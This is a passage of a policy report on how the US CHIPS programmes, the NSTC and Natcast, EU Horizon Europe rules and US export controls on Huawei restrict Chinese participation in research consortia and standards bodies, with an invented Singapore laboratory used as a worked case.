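NIST published its draft in March 2023 and received 27 submissions. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), whose members account for 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, supported the law's aims but argued that the draft would also restrict ordinary business. China buys about a third of the world's chips and has nearly 40 percent of global capacity for packaging and testing them, so most large chipmakers deal with Chinese companies constantly.

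The draft, for example, counted a patent licence as a transfer of technology, although patents are public documents and chipmakers routinely license them to each other to avoid lawsuits. A recipient that could not sign such a licence with a Chinese patent holder might be unable to sell the product the subsidy had helped it develop.

The association also objected to the draft's effect on technical standards, the shared specifications that let different companies' products work together. Many Chinese companies that meet the definition sit on the international committees that write these standards. The association argued that the committees would not expel members to comply with an American law, so the American companies would have to leave. It pointed out that the Commerce Department had made much the same argument in 2022, when it relaxed export controls for standards work.

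NIST accepted many of the industry's requests, but not all.

| Activity with a foreign entity of concern | Final rule |
|---|---|
| Work on technical standards | Exempt |
| Patent licences | Exempt |
| Research among a recipient's own staff and related companies | Exempt, even if some of them are in China |
| Technical work needed to use an outside packaging or testing plant | Exempt |
| Warranty, repair and customer support | Exempt |
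| Joint research already under way | Allowed if the funding agreement records it |
| Testing chemicals and materials for use in chipmaking machines | No exemption |
| Fundamental research and work with published information | No exemption |

Several exemptions reflect how much American companies depend on China. NIST allowed technical work with Chinese packaging plants partly because the industry could not easily replace them, and partly because it judged that plants handling finished chips posed little risk. Chinese companies already belonged to standards bodies that the US government does not control, so a ban on joint standards work would have been a weak way to exclude them. NIST accepted that such a ban would instead shut American companies out.

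The refusal to exempt published information is harder on scientists. NIST acknowledged that such information is already public, but argued that partners working on it together might make further advances that benefit the Chinese side. By this reasoning, joint research can leak knowledge even if neither partner starts with a secret. The argument would apply to almost any successful collaboration, which may be why the rule applies it only to a list of sensitive technologies.

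### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

The CHIPS Act also required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) as a consortium of public and private members. In February 2024 four federal bodies founded it together with Natcast, a nonprofit created to run it. The Department of Commerce's *Consortium Agreement to Establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center* gave Commerce three votes on the steering committee and the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation one each. A seventh vote went to the private sector, but the Commerce Secretary had to approve whoever held it. Commerce expected to be the main funder in the early years.

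According to Natcast's *Driving Collaboration and Innovation*, every member needed a "meaningful U.S. presence" when it joined and afterwards, and foreign entities of concern could not join. The published requirements did not include American ownership, so NEC's American plant would have counted in its favour.

Core members, such as chipmakers and universities, could compete for research grants and serve on the board that advised on the research agenda. For an extra fee, they would later be able to use the centre's intellectual property and its equipment for making and packaging experimental chips. Affiliate members, such as investors and training organisations, had access to events, reports and workforce programmes.

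In a letter to members, Natcast (2025) reported that 200 organisations had joined in the 11 months since membership opened. The two-part rule evidently did not stop the centre from recruiting widely. But much of what it offered, including joint research projects and shared intellectual property, was not due until 2026, so the membership figures are evidence of interest rather than of shared research.

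### How Commerce ended Natcast's role

Natcast sent that letter on 4 September 2025, about a week and a half after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was taking back $7.4 billion from the organisation. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) gives the fullest account, drawing on five anonymous people who had served on Natcast's board or overseen the organisation from federal agencies.

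Lutnick based his legal argument on a Justice Department opinion that the Biden administration had created a corporation to act as a government agency without the specific authority from Congress that the law requires. The department had informally advised the Biden administration that the plan was lawful, but now considered that advice mistaken. Lutnick concluded that the funding agreement had no legal force. He also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists and objected that the agreement would bind future administrations to annual payments.

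Natcast wrote in its own defence that Commerce supervised it closely: Commerce approved its operating budget, reviewed its work weekly, and had to approve the release of money for major projects. It added that an outside auditor had recently given its accounts a clean opinion. One of Zhang's sources, a former board member, went further and thought Commerce had too much control because it could veto every programme. Another source recalled that officials in both administrations had thought Commerce had too little control.

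The research had slowed before the announcement. One source told Zhang that after the Trump administration took office, Natcast could not get Commerce's leadership to approve new awards, its research agenda or its investment fund. Three planned facilities then lost their funding: a design centre in California, a packaging plant in Arizona, and a centre in Albany, New York, for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which makes the finest chip patterns. Commerce and Natcast had planned to spend up to $825 million on the Albany centre. Natcast laid off most of its staff.

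### The centre since 2026

The CHIPS Act still required a centre, so Commerce kept the name and took over the work. NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026), issued in March, defines the members as organisations that have won CHIPS research awards, federal agencies, and any others that NIST's research office invites. The office also runs the centre. Members may offer information on research priorities, and the office may consider their views on investments, but the charter gives them no vote. The charter creates no legal rights, and a Commerce official can change it at any time by notifying the members.

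DLA Piper's *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026), a law firm's guide for applicants, points out that the charter sets out no governing bodies and few duties for members. The charter also contains no rules for sharing results. A research consortium needs such agreed rules, so the new centre is closer to a group of grant recipients, at least until NIST publishes the further guidance it has promised.

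The funding call now contains most of the detail. Applicants must be formed under American law and have their principal place of business in the United States. Projects should cost at least $10 million, and the government may ask for shares, royalties or licences in return for funding. NIST can also buy a stake in a company without funding a particular project, but the company must then disclose any foreign owners and any connections to foreign entities of concern.

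Judging by its first results, the programme seems to deal with companies individually. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reports final awards in October to four companies, each of which will do its own research on power semiconductors or related materials and modules.

### Depending on one government

None of Lutnick's reported reasons for ending Natcast's role concerned foreign members. The centre had excluded everyone Congress told it to exclude, but this did not protect it from a dispute within the American government. A foreign company with an American laboratory could pass the security test and still lose its place in the consortium because an election had changed the leadership of the Commerce Department.

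SEMATECH was better placed than the NSTC to survive a change in Washington. Its members paid half the costs and each had a vote, so they could carry on when the Pentagon stopped paying. The NSTC's private members shared one of seven votes on a committee whose chair the Commerce Secretary chose. Natcast's creators expected it to become self-supporting. Their model was imec, a Belgian chip research centre that began in 1984 with only government money and by 2024 got 75 percent of its budget from industry. Imec's history suggests that a consortium can start with a single public funder if that funder stays long enough for others to take over. Natcast lost its long-term agreement about 16 months after signing it.

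The legal objection was also specific to Natcast, because Congress had required a consortium but had not expressly authorised a new corporation to run it. A consortium that companies founded, or one whose operator Congress named in law, would not have faced this objection, though it could still lose its public money.

A former Commerce official told Zhang that, after spending years on Natcast, many companies would probably not engage with its replacement. It is too early to check this prediction. The October awards show that some companies still want funding, but applying for a grant takes much less trust than sharing research with competitors in an organisation that the government can redesign at will.

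The membership rules in the current call include a "foreign adversary" test that goes further than the 2023 regulation. NIST has already amended the call once without asking the centre's members to vote, so a foreign partner that is eligible for one round of funding cannot be sure of being eligible for the next.

### The National Science Foundation's ban

The 2022 legislation contains a separate ban for the National Science Foundation's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships. According to NSF, no company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies may receive or take part in any of the directorate's grants, programmes or other activities. The ban has no ownership threshold of its own.

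WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the June 2026 update added Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, along with makers of electric vehicles, solar panels and robots. The Pentagon removed ten companies after finding that they did not operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The list covers only Chinese military companies that do operate there, according to the title of the official notice from the Department of Defense (2026). A company that works for the Chinese military but has no American business therefore falls outside the NSF ban, even though the ban is meant to address military risk.

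The law that created the list set no immediate penalty for being on it. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the consequences come from other rules, such as those on government contracts, and that a listed company is more likely to be added to the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. That second list is part of the definition of a foreign entity of concern. This hardly matters for Alibaba and Baidu in the CHIPS programmes, because having their headquarters in China already excludes them.

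### An invented case

Suppose an AI laboratory is registered in Singapore, where its executives work. A Chinese state fund owns 30 percent of it, and it has a research office in Beijing. It does no business in the United States and is not on any US list.

| Rule | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|
| CHIPS research programmes | Excluded, because the Chinese state holds more than 25 percent |
| Technology clawback | A chipmaker with a factory subsidy could lose it by developing a quantum chip with the laboratory |
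| NSTC membership under Natcast | Excluded as a foreign entity of concern, and for lack of a US presence |
| NSF technology directorate | Outside the ban, because the Pentagon has not listed it |

The state fund could solve the first problem by selling a third of its stake, leaving it with 20 percent. That works only if other investors from the four countries hold less than 5 percent in total. If a private company in Shanghai bought the shares, the combined Chinese holding would still be 30 percent. Under the current funding call, even a 20 percent stake would be too large if it let the fund control the laboratory's policies or senior appointments.

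If the laboratory passed those tests, it could join a CHIPS project as a partner. However, NIST does not allow non-public results to go to a subsidiary operating in China, and the Chinese researchers in the laboratory's Beijing office are foreign entities of concern. A researcher who moved from Beijing to the Singapore office would no longer be one once there. If the executives moved to Beijing and ran the laboratory from there, the whole organisation would be excluded again, regardless of who owned it.

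Whether the clawback applies depends on the subject of the research. With the state fund's stake still at 30 percent, the subsidised chipmaker could write technical standards with the laboratory without risking its award. It could probably also work with the laboratory on ways of testing chatbots for dangerous answers, because the rule lists only chips and electronics, not AI software. The Commerce Secretary could add AI software to the list. The clawback would not apply to an American AI developer that had taken no factory subsidy.

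If the laboratory opened an office in California, it would have the American presence that Natcast required of members, but it still could not join while the state fund kept its stake. The Pentagon could also then add the laboratory to its list if officials decided that it was a Chinese military company, and the NSF ban would apply to it.

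## Third-country restrictions in Horizon Europe

The European Commission's *Horizon Europe* (2021) is a guide for applicants in China to the EU's research programme. Since 2026 the Commission has barred those applicants from most of the programme's research projects. It introduced the restrictions in steps, mainly under a legal power that does not require it to show a security threat.

Horizon Europe runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of €93.5 billion. Much of the money goes to joint projects by organisations in several countries, so a typical project works like a research consortium with a fixed end date.

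### Joining a project and getting paid

Organisations from any country can join a Horizon Europe consortium by default, but the EU does not fund all of them. The basic rules for 2026 and 2027 are in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes*, which apply to most calls (invitations to apply for funding on a set topic).

| Where the organisation is based | Does the EU pay it? |
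|---|---|
| EU member state | Yes |
| Associated country (22 in all, including the UK, Israel, Canada and South Korea) | Yes |
| Low- or middle-income country on the Commission's list | Yes |
| Any other country, such as the United States or Singapore | Only if the call provides for it or the project cannot do without the organisation |

Organisations that receive no EU funding normally take part as associated partners. They do not sign the grant agreement, cannot charge costs to the project, and do not count towards the consortium's minimum size. That minimum is normally three independent organisations in three different countries, of which at least one must be in a member state and the other two in member states or associated countries.

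The low- and middle-income list includes Iran and North Korea, two of the four countries targeted by the American "foreign entity of concern" rules, although organisations under EU sanctions cannot take part. China is not on the list. According to Science|Business, a research policy news service, China was eligible for EU money as a lower-income country until 2014, when it lost that status along with India, Russia and Brazil.

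Association used to be open only to countries in Europe's neighbourhood, such as Norway, Switzerland and Israel, as Times Higher Education's *Will the next Horizon Europe be anything non-EU states want to join?* explains. In 2023 New Zealand became the first associate from further away, followed by Canada and South Korea. The Horizon regulation requires such countries to have good research capacity, an open market economy that treats intellectual property fairly, and respect for human rights backed by democratic institutions. China would have great difficulty meeting the last condition. Countries can also associate with only part of the programme, as South Korea did with the part that deals with global challenges and industrial competitiveness.

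### Articles 22(5) and 22(6)

Article 22(5) of the Horizon Europe regulation lets the Commission limit calls related to the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security" to organisations from member states and any other countries it names. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also exclude an organisation based in the EU or an associated country, or set conditions on its participation, if a non-associated country or an organisation from one directly or indirectly controls it.

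Article 22(6) allows further eligibility criteria to reflect "specific policy requirements or the nature and objectives of the action". These criteria can include where an organisation is established. The Commission must be able to justify them, but the regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, does not require a link to security.

The Commission has applied Article 22(5) topic by topic. The European Commission's *Second biennial report on the implementation of the Global Approach* (2026) counts 33 such topics in the 2023–24 work programme and 37 in the 2025 programme, in fields such as quantum technology, batteries, space and critical raw materials. Some of these calls exclude China without naming it. Science|Business found 11 proposed projects on raw materials in 2023 whose lists of eligible countries included almost every country except China.

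The Commission used Article 22(6), the less demanding clause, for its broadest restriction, which excludes organisations in China from whole categories of project. The clause can also be used to address complaints about unequal treatment of European companies, which may have nothing to do with security.

The regulation sets no percentage threshold for control. In EU practice, control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over an organisation, directly or through intermediate companies, so a shareholder with less than half the votes can have it. Applicants to restricted calls must declare who owns and directs them. Suppliers of mobile-network equipment face a stricter check, which also covers state or party involvement in the company, its links to a government, its security practices and the laws of its home country. For Russia, however, the annexes set a percentage, excluding any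 organisation outside Russia that is more than 50 percent owned by Russian entities.

### The 2021 dispute over close allies

The first dispute over these powers concerned friendly countries. In 2021 the Commission proposed to keep organisations in the UK, Switzerland and Israel out of some quantum and space calls. Times Higher Education quoted a spokesman for Swissuniversities, which represents Switzerland's universities, as saying that exclusion would be a big break with the previous programme, Horizon 2020. Swiss universities wanted to take part in everything. The new emphasis on "strategic autonomy" affected only the largest part of the programme, on global challenges and industry, and not the European Research Council, which awards grants on scientific merit alone.

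None of the three countries was a military rival of the EU. Strategic autonomy means being able to act without depending on others, and a supplier in an allied country can also create dependence. SEMATECH's founders had reasoned much the same way about Japan.

The UK became an associated country in 2024 and Switzerland in 2025, but association does not guarantee entry to every call, because Article 22(5) lets the Commission choose which associated countries can take part. Under an amendment of December 2025, the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which supports start-ups, can invest in critical defence technologies. Only companies in the EU, Ukraine and the associated members of the European Economic Area (Norway and Iceland) can apply for this investment, which excludes British, Swiss and Israeli companies.

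A British-owned company based in Germany can still qualify if the German authorities approve guarantees that supporting it would not harm the EU's security and defence interests. American officials accepted a looser guarantee in 1990, when they relied on Nippon Sanso's promise of confidentiality.

### The 2023 ban on innovation projects

China's exclusion began with "innovation actions", projects that take a product or process close to the market, for example by building and testing prototypes. From the start of 2023, organisations in China could not join them in any capacity. A Commission spokesman told Science|Business that the work programme allowed for exceptions but contained none for 2023–24.

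Innovation actions made up a quarter of the calls in that work programme, but they had accounted for only one in ten of the Horizon 2020 projects with Chinese participants. The ban on Chinese participation in these actions affected work on climate change, where the EU still wanted to cooperate. For instance, Chinese researchers could not join a planned €15 million project on new ways of capturing carbon dioxide.

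The ban applied to organisations in China but not to their subsidiaries in Europe. In August 2023 the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, confirmed that the Commission would change the Horizon rules to reflect its view that the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE were high-risk. According to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *EU relations with China* (2023), this followed a revelation that EU money was reaching Huawei's European subsidiaries. The current annexes exclude high-risk suppliers, and anything they own or control, from projects to develop European communication networks.

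### The rules for 2026 and 2027

In late 2025 Science|Business obtained a draft that would remove China from about half of the programme. The Commission adopted the final work programme, worth €14 billion, on 11 December 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025).

Organisations in China are still banned from innovation actions. The work programme extends the ban to most "research and innovation actions", which aim to produce new knowledge or find out whether a new technology is feasible. These are closed to them unless the annexes or a particular call opens them. The table follows the annexes as they stood in May 2026.

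| Part of the programme | Research and innovation actions open to organisations in China |
|---|---|
| Cluster 1: health | None |
| Cluster 2: culture, creativity and society | Democracy and governance; cultural heritage and creative industries; social and economic change |
| Cluster 3: civil security | None |
| Cluster 4: digital technology, industry and space | None |
| Cluster 5: climate, energy and mobility | Climate science only |
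| Cluster 6: food, bioeconomy and environment | Biodiversity; food systems; pollution; land and oceans; rural, coastal and urban communities; environmental governance and observation |
| EU missions | Climate adaptation; oceans and waters; soil; joint calls |
| Widening participation and the European Research Area | Both areas |
| New European Bauhaus, on neighbourhoods | Green and inclusive communities; new funding models |
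| Cross-cutting calls | The shift to a "nature-positive" economy |

Individual calls can be stricter than the table. Science|Business' *Here’s how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026) reports that selected sensitive topics in culture, climate and the bioeconomy are also closed.

The rules depend on which part of the programme funds a project, rather than on how risky it is. Research on testing AI models for dangerous behaviour would most likely come under Cluster 4, where a Chinese developer cannot take part. The same developer might be able to join a Cluster 2 project on AI and democracy.

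The ban also covers only two types of project. It does not cover coordination and support actions, which pay for work such as networking, or the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which fund fellowships and staff exchanges. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions account for about half of all participation by organisations from non-associated countries, according to the Commission's biennial report. A civilian Chinese university can therefore still exchange researchers with European ones through the programme, unless a particular call forbids it. If the aim is to stop know-how from leaving Europe, this is a large gap, though it may be deliberate.

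### Whether an unfunded Chinese partner is still allowed

Accounts of the new rules differ on this point. The Next Web's *The EU’s strategic rebalancing of research partnerships with China* (2026) says Chinese organisations can still contribute as associated partners, usually with their own money. That was the usual arrangement for research projects before 2026.

The General Annexes bar organisations in China from participating "in any capacity" in innovation actions and closed research actions. The ban explicitly covers associated partners, subcontractors and third parties that contribute work or equipment, though the Commission can make exceptions case by case. In other research actions, a Chinese organisation can still be an associated partner, but it will normally have to fund its own participation.

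In closed projects, the Commission no longer accepts a partner's offer to pay, which suggests that it is mainly concerned about what the partner might learn.

### Chinese-controlled firms and the Seven Sons

Chinese-controlled firms in Europe face a narrower rule, based on Article 22(5). If the call conditions say so, they cannot join innovation actions in ten critical technology areas, including AI, advanced semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology, robotics and energy. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy*, a note for British applicants, also describes the restriction as applying only to calls that mention it. A Chinese-owned chip designer in the Netherlands could therefore join an ordinary research project on chips if the call had no control clause, but its parent company in Shanghai could not.

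The strictest rule concerns the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities, including Beihang University in Beijing, with close ties to military research. The annexes exclude every public university that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology administers or supervises, but do not list the seven by name. The exclusion covers all parts of the work programme, including climate research and staff exchanges. The annexes mention case-by-case exceptions to the general China ban, but not to this rule.

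It is easy to check whether a ministry supervises a university, but this is an imperfect indicator of whether the university does military work. Science|Business describes the University of Science and Technology of China, which joined an EU-funded project on quantum computing, as having links to quantum research for defence. That university belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not to the ministry, so only the general ban applies to it and it could still join an open climate project.

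### The invented laboratory under EU rules

The Singapore laboratory, in which a Chinese state fund holds 30 percent, has a better chance here than in the CHIPS programmes. The EU does not normally pay organisations in Singapore, so the laboratory would usually join as an associated partner at its own expense. It could take part in a Cluster 4 research project on AI, because the China ban depends on where an organisation is established. If its Beijing office is a separate Chinese company, that office could not help with the project, even as a subcontractor. An AI innovation project with a control clause would be harder to join, depending on whether the fund's stake gives it decisive influence. A 30 percent stake might do so if many small investors hold the other shares, but probably not if the founders hold most of the votes. Cutting the stake to 20 percent would help the laboratory's case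 but not settle it. A quantum call restricted to member states and named countries would exclude the laboratory regardless of its owners, unless Singapore was named.

### The Commission's reasons

The annexes give three kinds of reason for restricting Chinese participation. One is the failure of talks on a joint roadmap for science and technology, which the EU and China had agreed in 2019 to pursue. The EU wanted a "level playing field", meaning comparable conditions for its researchers and companies in China. According to the Commission, the talks made progress mainly on the conditions for research, not innovation.

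This justifies the 2023 ban better than the 2026 one. If the talks went better on research, it is odd to respond by closing most research projects. The Commission's definition of a research and innovation action partly answers this objection, because such projects can include testing and small prototypes as well as basic research. But the ban applies whether or not a project builds a prototype.

The Commission is also concerned about the "undesired transfer" of intellectual property. It argues that Chinese policy encourages such transfers, citing the industrial strategy Made in China 2025 and laws on data and national security. This concern may explain why health research is closed even though few health projects have an obvious military use. Biotechnology is commercially valuable and is one of the EU's critical technologies.

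The third concern is military, because China's policy of civil-military fusion aims to put civilian research to military use, while Horizon Europe may fund only civilian work. Several cases had already alarmed European officials. In May 2023, a Science|Business investigation found five ongoing EU projects with possible military uses that involved Chinese universities linked to the military. CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, reports in *The EU realpolitik turn in research cooperation with China* (2025) that RWTH Aachen in Germany and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands came under scrutiny for similar partnerships. These cases are evidence of the ties, but not that a particular weapon benefited from them. CEIAS also mentions three Germans arrested in 2024 on charges of spying for China. They allegedly passed on information about ship engines and helped export lasers illegally,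 which membership rules for research projects would not have prevented.

A successful roadmap could remove the complaint about unequal conditions as a reason for the ban, but it would not remove the military concern. Under the annexes, the Commission may review the criteria as policy develops.

### Chinese participation and the cost of the ban

China's part in the programme was already small, and its nature had changed. Science|Business counted the projects that Chinese organisations joined in the first two and a half years of each programme:

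| Programme | Projects with Chinese participants |
|---|---|
| Seventh Framework Programme (from 2007) | 82 |
| Horizon 2020 (from 2014) | 50 |
| Horizon Europe (from 2021) | 45 |

The largest drop came when the EU stopped funding Chinese participants automatically, although relations were also friendlier before then. The 2023 ban came too late to have much effect on the last figure. Sensors, databases and the internet were among the leading topics of joint projects under the two earlier programmes, but by 2023 most of the work was on subjects such as forests, pollution and climate.

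In November 2025, shortly before the Commission adopted the new rules, CEIAS found about 107 projects with Chinese participants in the EU's database. According to a South China Morning Post story carried by the Nigerian site News Express, some specialists expect the new ban to have a limited effect because collaboration in some of the closed fields was already at a historic low. But low participation after years of tightening is a poor measure of what Europe could gain from working with China. CEIAS cites annual research spending of $723 billion for China and roughly $410 billion for Europe.

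CEIAS accepts the need for safeguards but argues that heavy restrictions could slow European innovation just as Europe is trying to catch up. It prefers selective limits and checks on individual partners. Such checks would block fewer harmless projects, but each university would have to judge its partners' military ties, and the Aachen and Delft cases suggest that universities do not always do this well.

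Blas Mola-Yudego of the University of Eastern Finland, whose forestry project has six Chinese partners, told Science|Business in 2023 about trouble with visas and with using software in China, but said he also felt "a strong will to keep working together". Some partners in another project were uneasy when China asked for their home addresses and passport numbers.

Chinese commentators argue that the EU will suffer more than China. Zhong and Hu (2026) make this argument in *Excluding China from 'Horizon Europe' Backfires*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, and Caixin's *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026) predicts that Europe will suffer the consequences. China still works with the EU where it can. Dang (2026), in *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions*, reports that the two sides renewed joint funding for research on food, agriculture,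 climate and biodiversity until 2027.

In these joint projects the EU pays the European researchers and China's science ministry pays the Chinese ones. Neither side has to subsidise the other, but two governments must approve each project. In EcoNutri, which aims to reduce fertiliser use and water pollution, the Europeans had worked for nine months before the Chinese side received its funding, and the Chinese scientists missed the opening meeting. In another farming project, the Chinese partners won approval about six months after the project began. Such delays are probably tolerable in soil research, but they would be more serious in a field that changes every few months.

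### The programme after 2027

The EU is negotiating the rules for its next research programme, which starts in 2028, and close partners are worried again. The Russell Group and the German U15, which represent leading British and German universities, warned in June 2026 that proposed rules favouring EU organisations could harm collaboration in key areas. They want the programme to be open to all "trusted partners", according to Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could 'weaken collaboration with UK'* (2026).

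Israel could lose its place for reasons other than security. *‘BDS’s biggest victory ever’* (Eichner, 2026) reports on a proposal to make participation depend on respect for human rights, international law and the Genocide Convention, which Israeli diplomats were trying to defeat before a vote in the European Parliament.

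## Huawei and technical standards bodies

The American and European governments could choose who joined CHIPS and Horizon projects because they were paying for them. Companies and engineers run most technical standards bodies themselves, so these governments don't have the same power over them. But American export controls limit what an American company may tell a blacklisted one, and these limits disrupted standards bodies in 2019, when the Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

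### How export controls apply to a conversation

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs US export controls. Under these controls, "technology" is roughly the information needed to develop, make or use a product, and it can take the form of "written or oral communication", according to the bureau's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). An engineer who explains an unpublished design to a foreign company's staff may therefore have exported it, even if nobody ships anything. IEEE (2019), the US-based engineering society that develops the Wi-Fi standards, warned members that an email could count as an export and that violations could bring heavy fines or prison.

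Whether an engineer needs a licence depends on the technology and who is listening. The US Commerce Department lists sensitive items on its Commerce Control List. Less sensitive items that the regulations still cover are labelled EAR99, and companies can send them to most foreign customers without a licence.

The Entity List restricts exports to particular recipients. Officials can add an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Suppliers then generally need a licence to send it even EAR99 items, which usually don't require one. Officials review licence applications for Huawei with a presumption of denial.

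Published information is exempt from American export controls. Information counts as published once the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, for instance from a journal, an open conference or a subscription that anyone can buy. Huawei's engineers may read an American paper on antennas, but an American engineer might need a licence to discuss with them the unpublished research behind it.

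Members of standards bodies bring unpublished proposals, debate them in committee and produce a document for general use. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei on its Entity List, companies' lawyers had to decide whether drafts intended for publication already counted as public.

### What standards bodies did in 2019

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and another 46 affiliates that August. Huawei belonged to more than 400 standards bodies, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove (2020), and each body had to decide whether Huawei could remain a member.

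IEEE reacted first, by telling its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers. The ban had some legal logic, because reviewers see papers before the public does. A screenshot of the instruction spread on Chinese social media, and IEEE confirmed the ban on 29 May, as Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* recounts. Leading Chinese scientists protested. The South China Morning Post reported that IEEE lifted the ban on 2 June, after the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing. Under the new guidance, Huawei employees could review papers, speak at open conferences and vote on IEEE's governance, but they could join a technical email list only if the list or its archive was open to the public. IEEE told members to ask their own lawyers about private conversations.

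Standards committees waited much longer for an answer. On 22 May the bureau issued a temporary licence that allowed work with Huawei "as necessary" for 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks, in a recognised standards body. This left unclear whether other standards work was now illegal. The head of the American National Standards Institute argued that open standards work had never needed a licence. But more than two dozen consortia, including the groups behind Ethernet and HDMI, wrote to the department that some of them had suspended Huawei and others had limited it to non-technical activities. According to Hill's *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (2019), they feared that large companies shut out of American bodies would launch competing standards.

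In August the bureau withdrew the 5G clause as unnecessary and posted new advice. A former White House cybersecurity official, Schwartz (2020), in *Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei*, explains why this made matters worse. The advice prohibited many ordinary committee activities without a licence, including non-public working groups and demonstrations, if Huawei was involved. Standards bodies responded in three ways:

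- Some expelled Huawei, losing a major contributor and giving it a reason to build a rival standard.
- Some opened every meeting to the public, which made companies reluctant to discuss their plans.
- Many seem to have kept Huawei and barred American companies from any work in which it was directly involved.

In the bodies that kept Huawei on these terms, its engineers could speak while their American competitors stayed silent.

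### How far American participation fell

Officials and industry agree that American companies withdrew to some extent, but the evidence is mostly testimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) wrote that companies had "stopped sharing information and data" in international bodies because listed organisations were present, but gave no figures. One organisation told the bureau that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend. Harrell told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Responses to Questions for the Record* that the listing had "inadvertently hindered" American engagement.

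*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) examines participation in 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi, and the Internet Engineering Task Force. Huawei sent more people to all three than any other organisation, the first company to do so. But people from Western countries remained a clear majority, and the Chinese share of working-group chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendees. Attendance counts would not reveal the problem Schwartz described, in which an American engineer attended but said nothing.

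*Who steps into the void?*, Chen's study of 3GPP, comes closer to measuring influence. Chen tracked proposals made at 535 meetings by 67 companies outside the dispute. These companies gained influence if they had technology that could replace that of either side, or if they acted as go-betweens. Some of the influence the two sides lost therefore probably went to third parties. American officials worried mainly about Huawei. In April 2020 six Republican senators warned in a letter that Huawei was "well positioned to fill any gaps" (U.S. Senate, 2020). Chen's results suggest that other companies filled some of them too, though an American company that loses its say over a standard is no better off if a European competitor gains it.

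### The standards exemption

The bureau wrote an exemption in June 2020 and widened it twice.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the information | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Organisations on the Entity List, unless another control also applied | Any recipient |
| Where | In a formally defined "standards organization" | In any "standards-related activity" | The same, including work on mandatory standards and on those already published |
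| What companies may share | Low-level technology | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption know-how | The same |

The first version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), solved only part of the problem. Most commenters pointed out that other listed companies sat on the same committees. It was also unclear whether younger groups met the rule's definition of a standards organisation. In 2021 the Finnish company Nokia temporarily stopped contributing to the O-RAN Alliance, which develops specifications for mobile networks, apparently because three Chinese members were under American restrictions. According to Light Reading's *O-RAN Alliance made safer for US firms in controversial new rules* (2022), the alliance did not clearly meet the definition because its founders held vetoes. In 2022 the bureau responded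 by defining the activity instead of the organisation.

That version still failed to cover more than 400 organisations that the bureau had listed under other provisions since June 2020. Companies had to keep checking who was in the room. Since July 2024 they have needed to check only what they are sharing and why. Information is now outside the export regulations altogether if it passes two tests:

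1. It is EAR99, or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons (a light form of control), or belongs to certain categories of encryption technology and software.
2. Someone releases it for work on a published standard, or on one that the participants intend to publish.

Standards work can include drafting, revising or interpreting a standard and checking that products conform to it. It does not include private conversations about other subjects.

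The bureau justified the exemption on security grounds, concluding that the threat from giving up American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed parties. If American companies stayed away, others would write the standards and the Americans would have to redesign their products to comply. The bureau also gave the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets safety standards for aircraft, in which American and Russian aviation authorities both take part. Some of its members are under American export restrictions, but the bureau considered American participation crucial to air safety.

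The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation* (2022) also argues that the publication requirement "undermines any risk of unwanted transfer of proprietary technology". This is too strong, because although a company will not put a trade secret into a document that competitors can read, its engineers may reveal more while defending a proposal than the final text contains. The limit to low-level technology gives better protection because it applies to the discussion as well as the document.

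### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

The RISC-V Foundation left the United States before the first exemption appeared, moving its headquarters to Switzerland in March 2020 and becoming RISC-V International. The foundation oversaw an open instruction set, the basic commands through which software operates a processor. Anyone may design chips with it without paying for a licence. The Pentagon had supported the technology, but the foundation's more than 325 members included Huawei and Alibaba, and several foreign members worried about future American trade restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*.

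The organisation said it had complied with American law and was not evading any existing restriction. Fierce Sensors' *RISC-V moves to neutral Switzerland over trade disruption* quotes the organisation's statement that the move "alleviates uncertainty going forward". Its American members gained less from the move than its Chinese ones, because they remained subject to American law wherever the organisation was based.

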